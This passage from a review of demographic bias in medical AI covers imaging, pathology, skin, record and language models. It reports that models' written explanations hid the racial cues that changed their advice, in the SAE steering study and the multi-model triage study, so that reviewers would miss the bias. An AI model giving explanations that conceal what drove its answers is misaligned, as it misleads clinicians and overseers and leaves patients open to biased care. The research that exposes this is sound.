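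A model that performs worse for some patient groups could still improve access if doctors' gaps were larger. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared a foundation model called CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 Stanford X-rays. CheXzero had learned from Boston X-rays and their written reports, without disease labels. It was about as accurate as the radiologists or better on three conditions, with AUCs between 0.92 and 0.94. But its gaps in missed disease by sex, age and race were larger than theirs, with an especially large gap between White men and Black women.

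This is the most direct comparison with doctors, but its results are less certain than the paper suggests. About 5% of the images in the full Stanford collection are of Black patients. If the test images were similar, only about 36 of the 666 came from Black patients, and fewer still showed any one condition. The paper gives tiny probabilities that the differences arose by chance, one below 1 in 10¹³⁰. A few hundred images can't provide that much certainty. The figures probably come from treating 1,000 computer-generated resamples of the same images as new evidence. The paper also averages the three radiologists' results, so if one missed more disease in women and another in men, their gaps would partly cancel out.

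The age gaps are more convincing because they come from much larger datasets. On the Boston images, CheXzero wrongly marked sick women aged 18 to 40 as healthy about 20 percentage points more often than sick women over 80. In Spanish data, Yang and colleagues saw a gap of more than 20 points between these age groups for 45 of 48 findings. The largest gap, 100 points, was for tracheostomy tubes, which are breathing tubes in the neck. Missing one on an X-ray is unlikely to keep anyone from care, since anybody at the bedside can see it. The 24-point gap between women and men in spotting multiple nodules could matter far more, although only 102 images showed them.

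### Cancer slides

A patient has already got through several stages of care by the time a pathologist examines their tissue sample, but the result can still determine which treatment they are offered. For example, mistaking one type of lung cancer for another can keep a patient from getting the right drug.

In 2024, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, trained models mainly on slides from White patients and tested them on more than 4,300 people with cancer. The group's *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models* reports that the models were more accurate for White patients than for Black patients. The gap was 3.7 percentage points for identifying types of breast cancer, 10.9 for types of lung cancer and 16 for a brain tumour mutation that affects how patients respond to treatment. Foundation models reduced the gaps but did not close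 them.

A later Harvard Medical School study tested four pathology models on 20 types of cancer. According to Caruso's *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples*, their accuracy differed between groups in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. The models had trouble distinguishing types of lung cancer in African American and male patients, and types of breast cancer in younger patients. Some groups made up only a small share of the training data, but gaps sometimes appeared even when groups were about the same size. The researchers suspect that the models did better on cancers that were common in a group and relied on signs of mutations that are more frequent in some groups. Changing how they trained the models removed most of the gaps.

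The threshold explains these findings less easily than it explains the X-ray results, because the models often had to choose between types of cancer rather than decide whether a patient was ill. But with several groups and dozens of tasks, some gaps will appear by chance. Neither account compares the models with pathologists, so we can't tell whether using the models would widen the existing differences in diagnosis.

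### Skin images

Patients can use some skin models at home, and someone who photographs a mole and gets a reassuring answer may never make an appointment. Researchers usually group skin tones by the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest).

In *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types*, Housley, Samia and Motaparthi (2025) gave ChatGPT-4o, released in 2024, photographs of 324 skin conditions that doctors had confirmed by biopsy. The chatbot missed more melanomas and raised more false alarms on darker skin (types III to VI) than on lighter skin (types I and II). The threshold for flagging melanoma can't explain both errors, because lowering it for darker skin would reduce the missed cancers but add to the false alarms.

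*Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* tested four apps, including ChatGPT. Of the 136 answers for each skin-type group, 34 (25%) were correct for the lightest skin (types I and II), 30 (22%) for types III and IV, and 25 (18%) for types V and VI. With so few correct answers, the trend could easily be due to chance. The apps also recognised fewer than half of the malignant conditions as malignant, and did slightly worse than average at this on the lightest skin, so it would be unwise for patients of any skin tone to skip an appointment because of an app's result.

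Developers' own tests of specialised models disagree about the gap:

- *DermINO* (2025) reports that its model was about equally accurate on all six skin types.
- In *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025), the new model's worst result was 41% on the lightest skin. MedGemma 1.5, a medical model from Google, did worst on the darkest skin, at 28%. On a second set of images, the new model scored only 7% in its worst group, which the paper presents as an improvement on a rival's 1.4%.

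Independent tests suggest that skin tone may have a fairly small effect on how well skin models perform. Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant difference by skin type in any of eight models, though their test could have missed a moderate one. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) found a small effect in biopsy-confirmed images and raises the question of whether differences in the mix of diseases better explain why models fail on new patients. That would matter for access because a clinic whose patients have conditions that were rare in the training data could get poor results for people of every skin tone.

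Dermatologists may have similar gaps. In one study that Lotfinia and colleagues reanalysed, their error rates differed significantly between patient groups, but their overall ability to tell the conditions apart did not. The X-ray models showed the same pattern.

### From a test result to a patient's care

The gaps in these studies depend on the thresholds the researchers chose. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues chose a threshold that balanced missed disease against false alarms, while Lotfinia and colleagues set theirs to detect 80% of disease in a separate set of images. A hospital may use a different threshold. In the example with older and younger patients, lowering the threshold from 50% to 15% would reduce the share of sick patients the model misses from 20% to zero in the older group and from 43% to 29% in the younger group. Both groups would benefit, but the gap between them would grow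 from 23 to 29 percentage points.

Performance can also fall sharply in ordinary clinics. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes a model for diabetic eye disease that detected 87% of cases in its validation study. In public clinics in northern India, it detected 60% to 80%, partly because the cameras there took poorer pictures. At its worst, it correctly cleared only 14% of healthy people. If a clinic referred everyone the model flagged, 86 of every 100 healthy people would join the queue for a specialist, and people who were losing their sight would wait behind them.

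A doctor may catch what a model misses, or may trust the model and look less carefully. Yang and colleagues compared the model with radiologists working separately, so their results don't show what happens when a radiologist sees the model's answer first. The effect of a miss also depends on the patient. Someone struggling to breathe will probably get attention even if the model misses something on their X-ray, while someone with an early tumour and no symptoms may have no other chance of a prompt diagnosis. To measure lost access, researchers would have to record how long patients waited and what treatment they got, and none of these image tests did so.

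The tests also leave out people who never had a scan. If doctors send fewer patients from one group for X-rays, the sick people they don't send don't count towards any model's miss rate.

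## Experiments on what models learn about patients

The chest X-ray models that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues tested received only images, yet they missed disease more often in some racial groups than in others. One possible explanation is that a model can detect a patient's race from an image and that this affects the diagnosis. Explaining unequal access this way involves three claims: the learned representation contains information about race, the prediction uses it, and that use reduces patients' access to care. Researchers sometimes treat evidence for one claim as if it established the others. But a model could contain information about race without using it, or could use race in a way that improves access, as in the bowel cancer example, where including race made up for missing family histories.

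### How race affects a score that leaves it out

The simplest kind of risk score multiplies each fact about a patient by a weight and adds up the results:

score = constant + weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + …

Training chooses the weights that bring the scores closest to the label.

Suppose groups A and B are the same size and equally sick, but the label understates need by one point for everyone in group B because they get less care. A model that has an exact measure of need and knows each patient's group will subtract one point from every score in group B. The developers then take out the group but leave in the patient's postcode. Group B makes up 90% of patients in the north of the city and 10% in the south, and need is the same in both areas. The label is therefore 0.9 points too low for the average northern patient and 0.1 points too low for the average southern one. The best-fitting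 score is:

score = need − 0.1 − 0.8 × north

Here "north" is 1 for northern patients and 0 for southern ones. On average, patients in group B now score 0.82 points below their true need, and patients in group A score 0.18 points below it. The gap between equally sick patients in the two groups has shrunk from 1 point to 0.64. The change has also hurt the tenth of group A who live in the north, who now score 0.9 points below their true need.

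Adding more clues, such as a patient's language or type of insurance, would move the gap back towards one point. If the clues are unrelated to need, the share of the gap that remains equals the share of the variation in group membership that the clues explain.

This requires both a clue to the patient's group and a label that works differently for different groups. If the label had been accurate for everyone, the best weight for "north" would have been zero, even though the postcode would still have revealed a patient's likely group.

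The last layer of an image model usually does the same calculation. It multiplies the model's features, which are the numbers in its learned representation, by weights and adds up the results.

### Race in medical images

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to identify patients' self-reported race from images alone, which radiologists generally believe a person can't do. The networks' AUC, which here measures how well they separate patients of one race from the rest, was 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. The networks remained accurate on images from other hospitals.

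The researchers looked for an obvious explanation and didn't find one. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the diseases on a patient's X-ray gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and build reached only 0.65. Dimming the brightest parts of the X-rays, to hide differences in bone density, hardly affected the networks' performance.

The networks also recognised race in images that would be useless to a doctor. The AUC stayed above 0.95 when the researchers shrank the X-rays to 160 by 160 pixels, and some signal survived even at 4 by 4 pixels. Adding noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. One filter removed so much of the image that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell it was an X-ray, but networks trained on the filtered images still recognised race well.

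The information about race was spread across the image. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, divided each Boston X-ray into nine squares. Removing any single square left the AUC for recognising White patients at 0.90 or 0.91. Networks given only one square reached 0.81 to 0.88 for squares in the top two rows and 0.60 to 0.75 for those in the bottom row. A developer therefore can't crop or blur race out of an X-ray without also losing much of what a doctor needs to see.

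It remains unclear what the networks recognise. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports a similar experiment with ultrasound videos of the heart. The models predicted age and sex accurately, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not generalise well to other institutions. The study suggests that models infer race indirectly, from other known differences between the groups. This may not matter much for access to care, since postcode is also distinct from race but accounted for most of the gap in the example.

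### Notes with the race words removed

Written notes also reveal race. *Write It Like You See It* (Adam, Yang and colleagues, 2022) used more than four million nursing notes on about 58,000 Black and White patients at two hospitals, one in Boston and one in New York. The researchers deleted words such as "Black", "African-American" and "Caucasian" from the notes, and in New York they also deleted the names of neighbourhoods. Models trained on the remaining text still identified patients' race, with an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. After the researchers removed the 25 most revealing words for each race, the Boston AUC was still 0.73.

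Some of the clues to a patient's race were medical. Sickle cell disease and asthma are more common in Black patients and appear more often in their notes. Other clues may reflect differences in care. Words such as "reddened" and "bruising" strongly predicted that a patient was White, although Black patients bruise too, so nurses may be missing these signs on darker skin. Among married women in Boston, the word "husband" appeared in the notes of 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients. One model's prediction changed from Black to White when the researchers added a sentence calling the family "loving and caring".

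The researchers also asked 42 doctors to guess the race of ten patients from their notes. The doctors were right 54% of the time and described about three quarters of their answers as complete guesses. This isn't a fair comparison with the models, because the researchers had chosen four notes that a model got right, four that it got wrong and two that it was unsure about, so the model would have done no better than the doctors on those ten. Still, the result gives little reason to expect doctors to notice when a note reveals a patient's race to a model.

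To test whether such clues could affect treatment, Adam and colleagues simulated biased treatment decisions for 4,028 real Boston patients, half of them Black. They randomly assigned half the patients a condition that called for the treatment, then made White patients more likely to receive the treatment. They trained a simple linear model to predict these decisions from the condition and the words in the patients' real notes, without race as an input. When the simulated decisions had a racial gap of 10 percentage points, the model's recommendations had a gap of 3 points, and when the decisions had a gap of 30 points, the recommendations had a gap of almost 10.

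The 54,432 words play the same role here as the postcode in the earlier example. The gap shrank because the words are an imperfect guide to race. The researchers put the bias into the data themselves, so the experiment shows that a model can pick up bias this way, but not how often real models do.

### Containing race and using it

A model trained only to detect disease can also contain information about race. Researchers check for this with a probe. They train a network to detect disease, freeze everything except its final layer, and retrain that layer from scratch to predict race. When Banerjee and colleagues did this with a model trained on Boston X-rays, the probe reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for White patients and 0.80 for Asian patients. They concluded that disease models are likely to learn cues about race and "incorporate these cues in their decision making".

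Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, argue that even if a probe can predict a patient's group from a model's representation, the model may not use group to predict disease, because the probe has its own weights. Suppose the representation has two numbers, 3 and 1 for a patient in group A and 1 and 3 for a patient in group B. If the disease score adds the two numbers, both patients score 4. A probe that subtracts the second number from the first gets 2 and −2, so it can tell the two patients apart even though the disease score doesn't use that difference.

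But it could easily start to. If the label understates disease in group B, training may shift the weights from 1 and 1 to, say, 1.1 and 0.9, and the patients would then score 4.2 and 3.8.

Glocker and colleagues tested the probe itself by applying it to four networks and measuring how well it recognised each racial group in Stanford X-rays. The table gives the AUC.

| Network | White | Asian | Black |
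|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease in White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Untrained, with random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on everyday photographs had never processed an X-ray, so it can't have learned to use race in diagnosis. Yet the probe predicted race as well from this network's features as from those of the disease models. A successful probe is therefore almost no evidence that a model's diagnoses depend on race, although a failed probe would be evidence that they don't.

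Glocker and colleagues also looked for more direct signs that disease models use demographic information. They trained one network to predict disease, race and sex together. It predicted race much better than the probe had (by about 0.17 in AUC), but detected disease no better than a network trained on disease alone. Race and disease also seemed to vary independently in its representation. In the disease-only model, the researchers saw no clear pattern by race or sex, but images of younger patients clustered with the healthy images.

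The researchers also checked whether differences between the patients could explain the gaps in missed disease. They set the threshold so that the models marked 20% of all sick patients' images as having no finding, but the rate for sick Black patients was 23% at Stanford and 25% in Boston. When they resampled the test images so that racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease, the rate moved close to 20% for every group. This supports the argument that Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker later made against the underdiagnosis study.

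The models were still worse at detecting fluid around the lungs in Black patients at Stanford, and the researchers could not say why. They found no strong evidence that the models used race, but they warned that inspecting plots can miss weak connections. Resampling also cannot correct wrong labels.

### Shortcuts and new hospitals

Another way to look for signs that models use demographic information is to compare many models. If the demographic information in a representation has no effect on the predictions, models that contain more of it should be no less fair. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,456 models trained on Boston X-rays, varying the disease, the training method and the settings. The better a probe could identify patients' groups, the larger the gaps in missed disease between groups tended to be.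 For models trained to detect images with no finding, the correlation was 0.82 for age and 0.81 for sex and race combined. For models trained to detect fluid around the lungs, it was 0.71 for race.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the models use demographic shortcuts, relying on signs of a patient's age, sex or race that happen to correlate with disease in the training data. The correlations support this conclusion but don't prove it, because a training method could increase both the demographic information and the gap without one causing the other. Age is an especially difficult case because many signs of ageing in an X-ray are also real signs of disease.

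Changing the models gives better evidence. One method trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the first network's internal representation, and penalises the first network when those predictions are accurate. In ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart, the rate of missed disease differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. This method closed the gap with little change in AUC, as did another that concentrates training on the group on which the model performs worst.

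However, among the models that identified images with no finding, those with smaller gaps in missed disease tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups. Accurate scores can produce gaps in missed disease, as in the earlier example of older and younger patients, so closing those gaps can mean making the scores less accurate.

Removing shortcuts at one hospital also did not reliably make a model fair at another. Yang and colleagues tested the Boston models on five other collections of X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. In five of 16 combinations of disease and patient characteristic, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. They also tested a Stanford model in Boston. At Stanford, it wrongly marked sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate, but in Boston the rate was 3.2 percentage points higher for women.

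A hospital that buys a model can't rely on the developer's own fairness test. Yang and colleagues compared two ways of choosing a model across 42 combinations of hospital data, disease and patient characteristic. Choosing the model whose representation contained the least information about patients' groups led, on average, to smaller fairness gaps at other hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the developer's own data.

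The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The paper gives a probability below 1 in 10⁹³ that one of these differences arose by chance, but 42 comparisons are too few to support a figure that small. As in the CheXzero study, the calculation probably counts 1,000 resamples of the same results as new evidence. Only the Boston and Stanford collections record race, so the findings about race at a new hospital come from a single pair of hospitals.

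In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) took three foundation models' representations of Stanford X-rays and altered them so that no weighted sum of the numbers could reveal a patient's sex, race or age. They then trained new final layers to detect disease from these altered representations. The gaps in missed disease between age groups narrowed, which is good evidence that the original predictions had drawn on information linked to age.

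It is harder to say whether that information was only a shortcut, because the alteration would also have removed any real sign of disease that varies with age. The reported improvement is for age, so it doesn't settle the dispute about race.

### A race feature inside a language model

In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used a tool called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find a feature linked to race in language models. They then changed the feature and observed how the models' answers changed.

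As a language model processes a note, it turns each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, most of which have no obvious meaning on their own. A sparse autoencoder converts this list into a much longer set of features, about 16,000 in this study, with only a few active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable idea, such as surgery or pregnancy. A researcher can strengthen a feature or switch it off, convert the result back into the original kind of list, and let the model continue.

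The researchers studied two versions of Gemma 2, a fairly small model that Google released in 2024. They ran hospital discharge summaries from Boston through each version, recorded how strongly each feature activated, and trained a probe to predict whether the patient was Black or White. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race, but the single most useful feature distinguished Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller version and 0.72 in the larger one.

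This feature responded most obviously to words such as "African-American". In the smaller version, it also responded to early labour and high blood pressure in pregnancy, which are more common in Black patients, and to cocaine, incarceration, gunshot wounds and altercations with the police. The larger version had similar associations.

A public database described one feature as references to vehicle repairs, but in hospital notes it responded to mentions of replacement heart valves, so Ahsan and Wallace had another language model write new descriptions based on medical text.

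The researchers gave each model 500 short accounts of hospital stays and asked whether the patient was at risk of becoming "belligerent". Strengthening the race feature raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger one. Strengthening a feature linked to White patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 points in the larger one.

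The instructions required each answer to begin with the patient's race, and after the change, most answers said the patient was Black. But none of the explanations that followed gave race as a reason. One cited the patient's stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication instead. A doctor checking this explanation for racial bias would have found nothing wrong.

The experiment shows that the feature affects the models' answers, but the increases of 51 and 80 points don't measure the effect of race alone. The feature also responds to gunshot wounds and trouble with the police, so strengthening it may have introduced the idea of violence directly. The researchers chose how much to strengthen it partly by looking for the setting that produced the most "yes" answers without spoiling the text, so the effect could be much smaller in normal use.

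Ahsan and Wallace then tested whether switching the feature off would reduce bias. In a simple task, they asked the models to invent patients with a given condition. The table shows the percentage of invented patients who were Black.

| Condition | Unchanged model | Told to avoid stereotypes | Race feature switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
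| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

For each of three conditions, the researchers took between 223 and 437 real hospital accounts, added either "African-American" or "white" to the patient's description, and asked a model whether the patient was at risk. They also used 100 invented cases in which the patient should receive pain medication. Switching off the feature worked better than the instruction for all three conditions, but was much less useful in more realistic tasks.

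Before any correction, the models' answers differed by race on every task. If a model gave a 50% chance of "yes" for a patient described as White, describing the same patient as African-American would raise that chance to about 54% for cocaine abuse and 62% for fibroids. Differences of this size would change the answer only for patients whose chance of "yes" was already close to 50%. In the pain cases, the smaller version slightly favoured giving medication to Black patients, while the larger version slightly favoured giving it to White patients.

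This time the researchers switched off every feature they could connect with race, seven in one version and nine in the other. The racial difference didn't change in three of the five tests and fell only slightly in the other two. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race worked better, reducing the difference in four of the five. In the cocaine test, however, this instruction overcorrected and made the model more likely to say "yes" for white patients.

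Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complicated tasks, information about race is spread across many features and mixed with medical concepts. Switching off all these features could make the model worse at medicine, so a sparse autoencoder may be more useful for finding a troubling association than for removing it. The summaries and hospital accounts all came from one hospital, but the researchers found similar associations in OpenAI's larger gpt-oss-20b model.

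### Representations of whole medical records

The models most like the one in the nurse programme use structured records, which contain coded entries such as diagnoses. In *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*, Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025) compared six foundation models that turn these records into learned representations. They used data on more than six million patients from Columbia University's hospital system in New York and a Boston hospital. They then trained a simple linear model on the representations to predict each of 14 outcomes, including readmission and several diseases.

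The foundation models had smaller gaps between groups than models trained directly on the records. The researchers ranked the models from 1 (fairest) to 7 on differences by race, gender and how much care patients use. The foundation models' average ranks were all between 3 and 4, while the best conventional model averaged 6.1 in New York and 6.3 in Boston. The improvement was especially clear in the gap between patients who use a lot of care and those who use little, which is how Adams and Brown differ.

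That is encouraging, but ranks don't measure how large the gaps were. The outcomes also came from the same records as the inputs, so the comparison leaves out undiagnosed illnesses.

The representations had other weaknesses that could affect access. They offered little advantage for conditions that affect fewer than 1% of patients, such as one type of stroke, possibly because training had discarded the information that distinguishes those patients. A model built on Stanford records also did worse at Columbia than the same kind of model built on Columbia's own records. The average patient had about 118 distinct recorded events a year at Columbia and 29 at Stanford, so the same amount of illness may look different in the two sets of records.

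*Benchmarking Foundation Models with Multimodal Public Electronic Health Records* (2025) found that models performed similarly for men and women, but their performance varied notably by race and age, and their predictions were less accurate for older patients. Adding X-rays and written notes to the structured data improved the predictions without making the models less fair.

Neither study measured who would get a service. Jeanselme and colleagues note that their evaluation doesn't measure the effect on clinical decisions, and the experiments on images and notes also evaluated only predictions. Researchers could use existing records to simulate filling a programme's 300 places with each model's scores, then count how many equally sick patients from each group would be selected, much as Obermeyer and colleagues did in their audit of the care management algorithm. They would need a measure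 of illness that doesn't depend on having seen a doctor, such as the blood tests that everyone in UK Biobank took, to avoid repeating the records' omissions.

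## Experiments that change a patient's description and compare AI advice

Many researchers test language models for bias by writing two versions of a case that differ in one detail, such as the patient's race, and comparing the model's advice. They use this counterfactual test because language models rarely produce a score that researchers could check, and the internal features that encode race are hard to isolate. Economists had already used the method to study hiring discrimination by sending employers matching job applications under different names.

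### What changing one detail can reveal

Suppose Brown, the heart patient, arrives at an emergency department short of breath, and the hospital uses a language model for triage, which means deciding who needs to be seen first. The model rates him on the Emergency Severity Index, a scale used by most US hospitals that runs from 1 (needs treatment immediately) to 5 (can wait). To test the model for bias, a researcher gives it Brown's case twice, describing him once as a Black man and once as a White man. If the ratings differ, the cause is either the stated race or chance, since language models often give different answers to the same question. Researchers therefore test many cases and run each one more than once.

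The direction of the changes matters as well as their number. If the rating changes by one level in 10 of 100 cases, and the model rates the Black version as more urgent in five and the White version as more urgent in the other five, it is erratic but doesn't favour either race. If the split is eight to two, the model rates the Black version 0.06 levels more urgent on average across the 100 cases.

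A counterfactual test doesn't show which of two answers was right. It also can't detect harm that comes from the rest of the record, which is the same in both versions. For example, changing the word for Brown's race doesn't add the cardiology appointments he never had, so a model could give him the same rating under either label and still wrongly rank him below Adams.

### Nine models and 1,000 emergency cases

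In a study published in April 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, a press release from Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system that led the study.

The income result bears most directly on access. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients described as having a high income, and more often advised no further tests for those with a low income. The difference might reflect an assumption that poorer patients couldn't pay, but patients who aren't told that a scan would help can't look for a way to get one.

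By contrast, the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*.

The most widely repeated figure is that the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times more often for LGBTQIA+ patients, but summaries differ on what the baseline is. The wording is "than clinically indicated" in Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* and "than other groups" in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. These baselines can give different ratios. For example, doctors might assess 5 of 100 patients, while a model recommends assessing 10 of 100 patients in general and 30 of 100 gay patients. The model's rate for gay patients would then be six times the doctors'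 rate but three times its own rate for patients in general.

An earlier version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), gives a better idea of the size of the effects. It used 500 invented cases, 23 patient descriptions and a version of each case with no description. All nine models changed their mental health advice for some groups. GPT-4o, for example, was 73% more likely to recommend an assessment for a homeless patient. Only two models changed their triage advice significantly for any group. With all the models combined, describing a patient as Black, Native American, homeless or transgender led to about two extra urgent ratings per 100 patients.

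Even these small triage effects are uncertain. The 23 descriptions, nine models and four questions allow 828 comparisons, and about 40 of them would pass the usual test of significance by chance alone. The published study is more convincing on this point because its main patterns remained after a correction for multiple comparisons.

Some differences in advice are fair. A doctor might reasonably admit a homeless patient who has nowhere to recover, or ask how he is coping. It is much harder to justify recommending a mental health assessment for a gay patient with a broken wrist but not for a straight patient with the same injury.

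### Checking the advice against what happened next

UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes how a team led by Philip Jarrett found a way to tell whether a change in advice was a mistake. Using real emergency department records from Stanford and Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, the team paired patients who seemed equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated. They then asked three open-source models which patient should go first. Given only neutral medical information, the models chose the patient who later deteriorated well over half the time.

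The researchers then added 18 kinds of detail to the records, across 221,556 comparisons. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the most consistently harmful detail was a label saying that the patient visited the emergency department often. It led every model to give some of the sicker patients lower priority, in both hospitals' data, and changed the model's choice in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies changed the choice in up to 9.5%. Adding race, language or insurance status had no consistent harmful effect.

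This is stronger evidence of lost access than a change in advice about an invented patient, because the patients who moved down later got worse. The frequent-visitor label is especially worrying because people who can't get a regular doctor's appointment may go to the emergency department instead, then lose priority there for those visits.

The percentages are the largest effects the researchers found, so typical effects were smaller. The outcome is also an imperfect measure of need, because a very sick patient whom staff treated quickly might never have deteriorated and would then count as the one who could wait.

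Alexander reports that stigmatising wording did more harm than neutral wording in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But some of the paired phrases differ in fact as well as tone, such as "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" and "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". A patient who injected heroin today faces different medical risks from one who is stable on treatment, which is a reason for the advice to differ, though not necessarily for the patient to wait longer.

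### A small racial difference that teams of models don't remove

*Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) found that race did affect triage, in favour of Black patients. The study tested Qwen3, Mistral Small 3.1, Llama 3.3, Phi-4 and the medical model MedGemma on 120 real visits to the same Boston hospital. Changing the patient from Black to White changed the urgency rating by at least one level in 6% to 11% of answers. In most of these, the Black version was rated more urgent. Llama rated the Black version more urgent 99 times and the White version more urgent 11 times. The split was 63 to 26 for Phi-4, the most balanced of the five.

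This doesn't necessarily contradict Jarrett's result. In Alexander's account, the researchers added each detail to the patient who later deteriorated and looked for harmful changes. If adding the word "Black" led to that patient being rated slightly more urgent, the change would not have counted as harmful.

Wang and colleagues mainly studied what happens when several copies of a model work as a team. Five copies each rated the patient, read some of the others' ratings over two rounds and revised their own. A final step combined the five ratings into a decision. A team can average out its members' random mistakes, as developers hope, but not a tendency that all five copies share.

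The researchers tried four arrangements that varied whose ratings each copy could read. In all 20 combinations of model and arrangement, the team of copies on average rated the Black version more urgent than the White version, by 0.02 to 0.07 levels. If every change is one level, a gap of 0.05 means that changing the label from White to Black moves five more patients in 100 up than down. The team also rated Hispanic and Asian versions slightly more urgent than White versions in nearly every combination.

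On 60 cases that the researchers could check against the hospital's own ratings, the models were wrong by 0.7 to 1.0 levels on average, at least ten times the racial gap. A hospital choosing among these models should worry first about these larger errors, which affect patients of every race.

The researchers then removed the patient's race from the text used in the team's final step. This changed the gap by at most about 0.02 levels and didn't consistently shrink it, because the five copies had already read the patient's race and their ratings reflected it. In one case, three of the five rated the Black version a full level more urgent than the White version, and the other two then changed their ratings to agree. The final step therefore received more urgent ratings for the Black version, whether or not its text mentioned race.

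Telling the model to ignore race at the final step also failed. When the researchers warned every copy about stereotypes, the gap grew in 17 of the 20 combinations. For Phi-4, the average gap rose from 0.033 to 0.078 levels. The experiment doesn't show why, but the warning may have made the models overcorrect, as a similar instruction did in Ahsan and Wallace's cocaine test.

A reviewer reading the models' explanations would have had trouble noticing any of this. In a further run, the researchers collected 1,983 explanations from cases where the team's decision differed by race, and none mentioned race.

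The gap did shrink when each of five copies received a different version of the patient's description, with the race given as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, or left out. When the copies also received one another's ratings, the difference between the ratings for the "Black" and "White" versions fell by 67% to 94%. That drop measures agreement among the copies. The team's final decision could not depend on the patient's race, because the team always received the same five versions.

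A simpler remedy, removing race from the case before any copy received it, worked just as well. The gap was then zero by design, and accuracy hardly changed. For a short case in which race appears as a single word, a hospital seems to need nothing more elaborate. Real notes are more difficult because they can reveal race through many other words, as the nursing notes did, and the researchers didn't test either remedy on such notes.

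### Doubtful notes and ambulance rides

A doctor's choice of words can change a model's advice more than the patient's race does. For *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote one case for each of four conditions that often attract stigma: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, which causes widespread pain. They then reworded neutral phrases to doubt, blame or insult the patient, but left test results and vital signs unchanged. For example, a patient who "still has 10/10 pain" became one who "is insisting" that the pain is 10/10.

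The nine models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose among four levels of care. For the patient with cirrhosis, the lowest level was a reminder to follow his treatment, and the highest also included treatment for fluid build-up and a referral for a possible liver transplant. For the patient with obesity and a painful knee, the options included an MRI scan and a referral to a surgeon.

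All nine models tended to recommend less care after reading the stigmatising notes. A single stigmatising sentence was enough to change the recommendations significantly, and more sentences had a larger effect. Expressions of doubt reduced the recommended care the most, especially for fibromyalgia, which no blood test or scan can confirm. The wording had a much larger effect than the patient's name, age, sex or race, which the researchers also varied.

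The scoring rated more care as better, which isn't always true. For sickle cell pain, the top score went to the strongest dose of an opioid. Some of the altered phrases also changed the facts slightly, since a patient who "frequently overuses oxycodone" may be at more risk than one who "sometimes requires more" than prescribed. But neither problem explains why a patient should lose a referral because someone doubted his pain.

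The researchers tried two remedies on the model that had done worst for each condition. Letting it reason for longer reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Asking it to first rewrite the note in neutral language worked less well. The main experiment ran the models with reasoning off or at its minimum, so a hospital that lets its model reason for longer might see smaller effects.

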